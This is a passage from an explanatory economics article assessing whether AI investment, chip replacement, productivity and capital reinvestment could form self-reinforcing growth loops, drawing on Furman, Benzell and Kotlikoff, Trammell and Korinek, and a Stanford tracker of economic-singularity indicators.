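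An investment boom raises output only while people are building. In a feedback loop, the finished data centres earn enough to replace their chips as they wear out and to buy more. If two-thirds of the $1 trillion went on chips, replacing them at the 30% yearly rate assumed in GATE would cost about $200 billion a year, leaving about $100 billion of revenue for electricity, staff and everything else. AI therefore earns barely enough to maintain its present stock of chips, and outside money is funding the expansion. Revenue is growing very fast, and it leaves out what companies gain from using AI in their own products. But Bernstein thought that justifying the $6 trillion of spending planned through 2030 would take $2 trillion to $3 trillion of revenue, and Capital Economics considers even $2 trillion by the early 2030s very unlikely.

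In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates how much building data centres has itself added to US GDP. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to compare actual spending on data centres with its earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was above that trend by 1.3% of GDP, but the extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment was imported and imports don't count towards GDP. Including the stock market boom that accompanied the building, which made shareholders richer, the gain was about 0.6%.

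Furman's projections resemble those for an investment boom. If spending stays at 1.6% of GDP, the gain in GDP reaches about 0.45% by the end of 2028 and then levels off, so growth returns to its old rate. The gain keeps increasing only if spending keeps rising. If the boom ended and AI stocks lost their gains, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter of a point in the year after.

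Furman's simulation can't show whether a loop is under way, because it leaves out productivity gains from AI, which a loop would need to pay for the next round of chips. It also covers only the United States. The imported chips are part of output in places such as Taiwan and South Korea, so a loop in the world economy could be stronger than US data suggest. But building data centres competes with other uses of money. US private investment outside data centres and computing equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

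Other estimates look larger because they count spending without comparing it with what would have happened otherwise. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*, reported an earlier calculation by Furman that growth in the first half of 2025 was almost zero excluding data centres and information technology. But without that investment, the United States would also have imported less, and lower interest rates would have encouraged other building. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to the 2.1% annualised growth of the first quarter of 2026, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts.

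US statistics may also leave out most of the income that Nvidia generates in the country, and so understate GDP growth by about 0.3 points, according to a report listed on Epoch AI's *Phil Trammell* page. That is as large as Furman's estimate for data centres.

Productivity gains would be better evidence of a loop, and so far they are hard to find. Furman sees signs of a small gain but calls them debatable. Carollo and colleagues think the recent rise in US productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI. Luck notes in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that total factor productivity, adjusted for how hard people and machines are worked, grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026.

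### Would the owners of machines keep investing?

However productive AI became, the economic loop would stop if nobody reinvested the gains. *Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) simulates an economy in which better software eventually makes everyone poorer. People work when young, save part of their wages, and spend everything they own in old age. Goods are made with software and machines, and people either write software or provide services.

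In the simulation, the share of software that survives from one generation to the next suddenly rises from zero to 70%. Demand for programmers jumps, wages rise and national income climbs to 7.8% above its starting level. Old software then accumulates, and new programmers have to compete with code written by people who have retired or died. Wages end up 24.8% below their starting level. Since all saving comes from wages, the stock of machines shrinks by about two-thirds, and national income ends up 4.2% below its starting level. Each period lasts 30 to 40 years, so the decline takes generations.

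The result depends on how much people save. In the version above, young workers save 20% of their earnings. When Benzell and colleagues raise the saving rate to 85%, national income ends up 16.8% higher. The decline also disappears if software and machines are perfect substitutes, because extra software then doesn't reduce the value of new software.

Trammell and Korinek reply that better machines raise the return on investment. Under a standard rule, an investor's spending grows at a rate equal to the return minus the investor's impatience, all divided by a measure of reluctance to postpone spending. If impatience is 2% a year and that measure is 2, a return of 10% makes spending grow by 4% a year, and a return of 50% makes it grow by 24%. Spending can keep growing that fast only if wealth does too, so the investor has to go on reinvesting.

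This argument depends on somebody holding wealth for a very long time. In *Robots Are Us*, each generation instead starts with only its wages and spends all its savings before it dies. Even if young people saved every dollar they earned, the next period's capital could not exceed one generation's wages. If robots kept wages from rising, capital would stop growing however high the return, and the loop would have no gain. Benzell and colleagues acknowledge that their result would not arise if families cared about their descendants as much as about themselves, since parents would then pass on the capital.

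Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, argues that there is hardly any evidence of such widespread generosity in rich Western countries. But Kotlikoff allows that some owners might have more than they can spend in a lifetime and leave the rest to heirs, who would spend it over time. Ownership of AI is highly concentrated, which makes this more likely. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on income from capital save more than those who live on wages, so a shift of income from workers to owners could raise total saving.

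The present boom offers some support to both sides. The largest technology companies are investing heavily in data centres, and a company, unlike a worker, doesn't have to run down its capital before retirement. But shareholders are also spending part of their gains. CBS News reports that richer Americans who own AI stocks have driven much of the recent growth in consumer spending. This spending can raise output while workers and factories are idle, but it isn't invested in more chips.

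Reinvestment also depends on policy. Benzell and colleagues find that carefully designed redistribution can prevent the decline, for example by taxing the older generation's gains and transferring enough to the young to maintain the capital stock.

### Telling the loops apart

The loops should leave different traces in the data.

| Measure | If the software loop leads | If the economic loop leads | Situation in 2026 |
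|---|---|---|---|
| Software progress with computing power and staff held constant | Speeds up | Slows | Not observable, because both are still growing |
| Output per worker | Little change at first | Rises quickly | Growing at about its recent rate |
| Capital's share of the cost of electronics, including all suppliers | Little change at first | Rises towards 100% | Flat or slightly falling |

The last two readings come from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, updated in July 2026. The share for electronics is the most direct test of the chip production loop. It measures how much of a dollar spent on electronics eventually pays for capital instead of labour, counting the suppliers of parts, the suppliers of the machines that make those parts, and so on up the supply chain. At 100%, production would involve no human work at any stage.

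The lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation. Of its 12 indicators, six are neutral, four show mild evidence and two show strong evidence. The last two are capital's share of income and the share of business assets in software and research. Both were already rising long before generative AI, and the lab's method counts the continuation of an old upward trend as evidence, so they are of little use for judging AI in particular.

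The software loop could still be under way even if the tracker shows nothing unusual. Trammell and Korinek note that ordinary economic statistics would give little advance warning of an explosion that begins in research. Detecting one requires data from inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

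A slump in chip spending would be a natural test of the research loop, since past algorithmic progress has depended on growing computing power. The slump would have to be deep, because companies now add far more chips each year than they retire. The stock of chips would stop growing only when spending fell to what it costs to replace old ones. If software then kept improving as fast as before, the research loop would be stronger than its critics think. If progress slowed, the money that paid for chips was probably driving much of the improvement.
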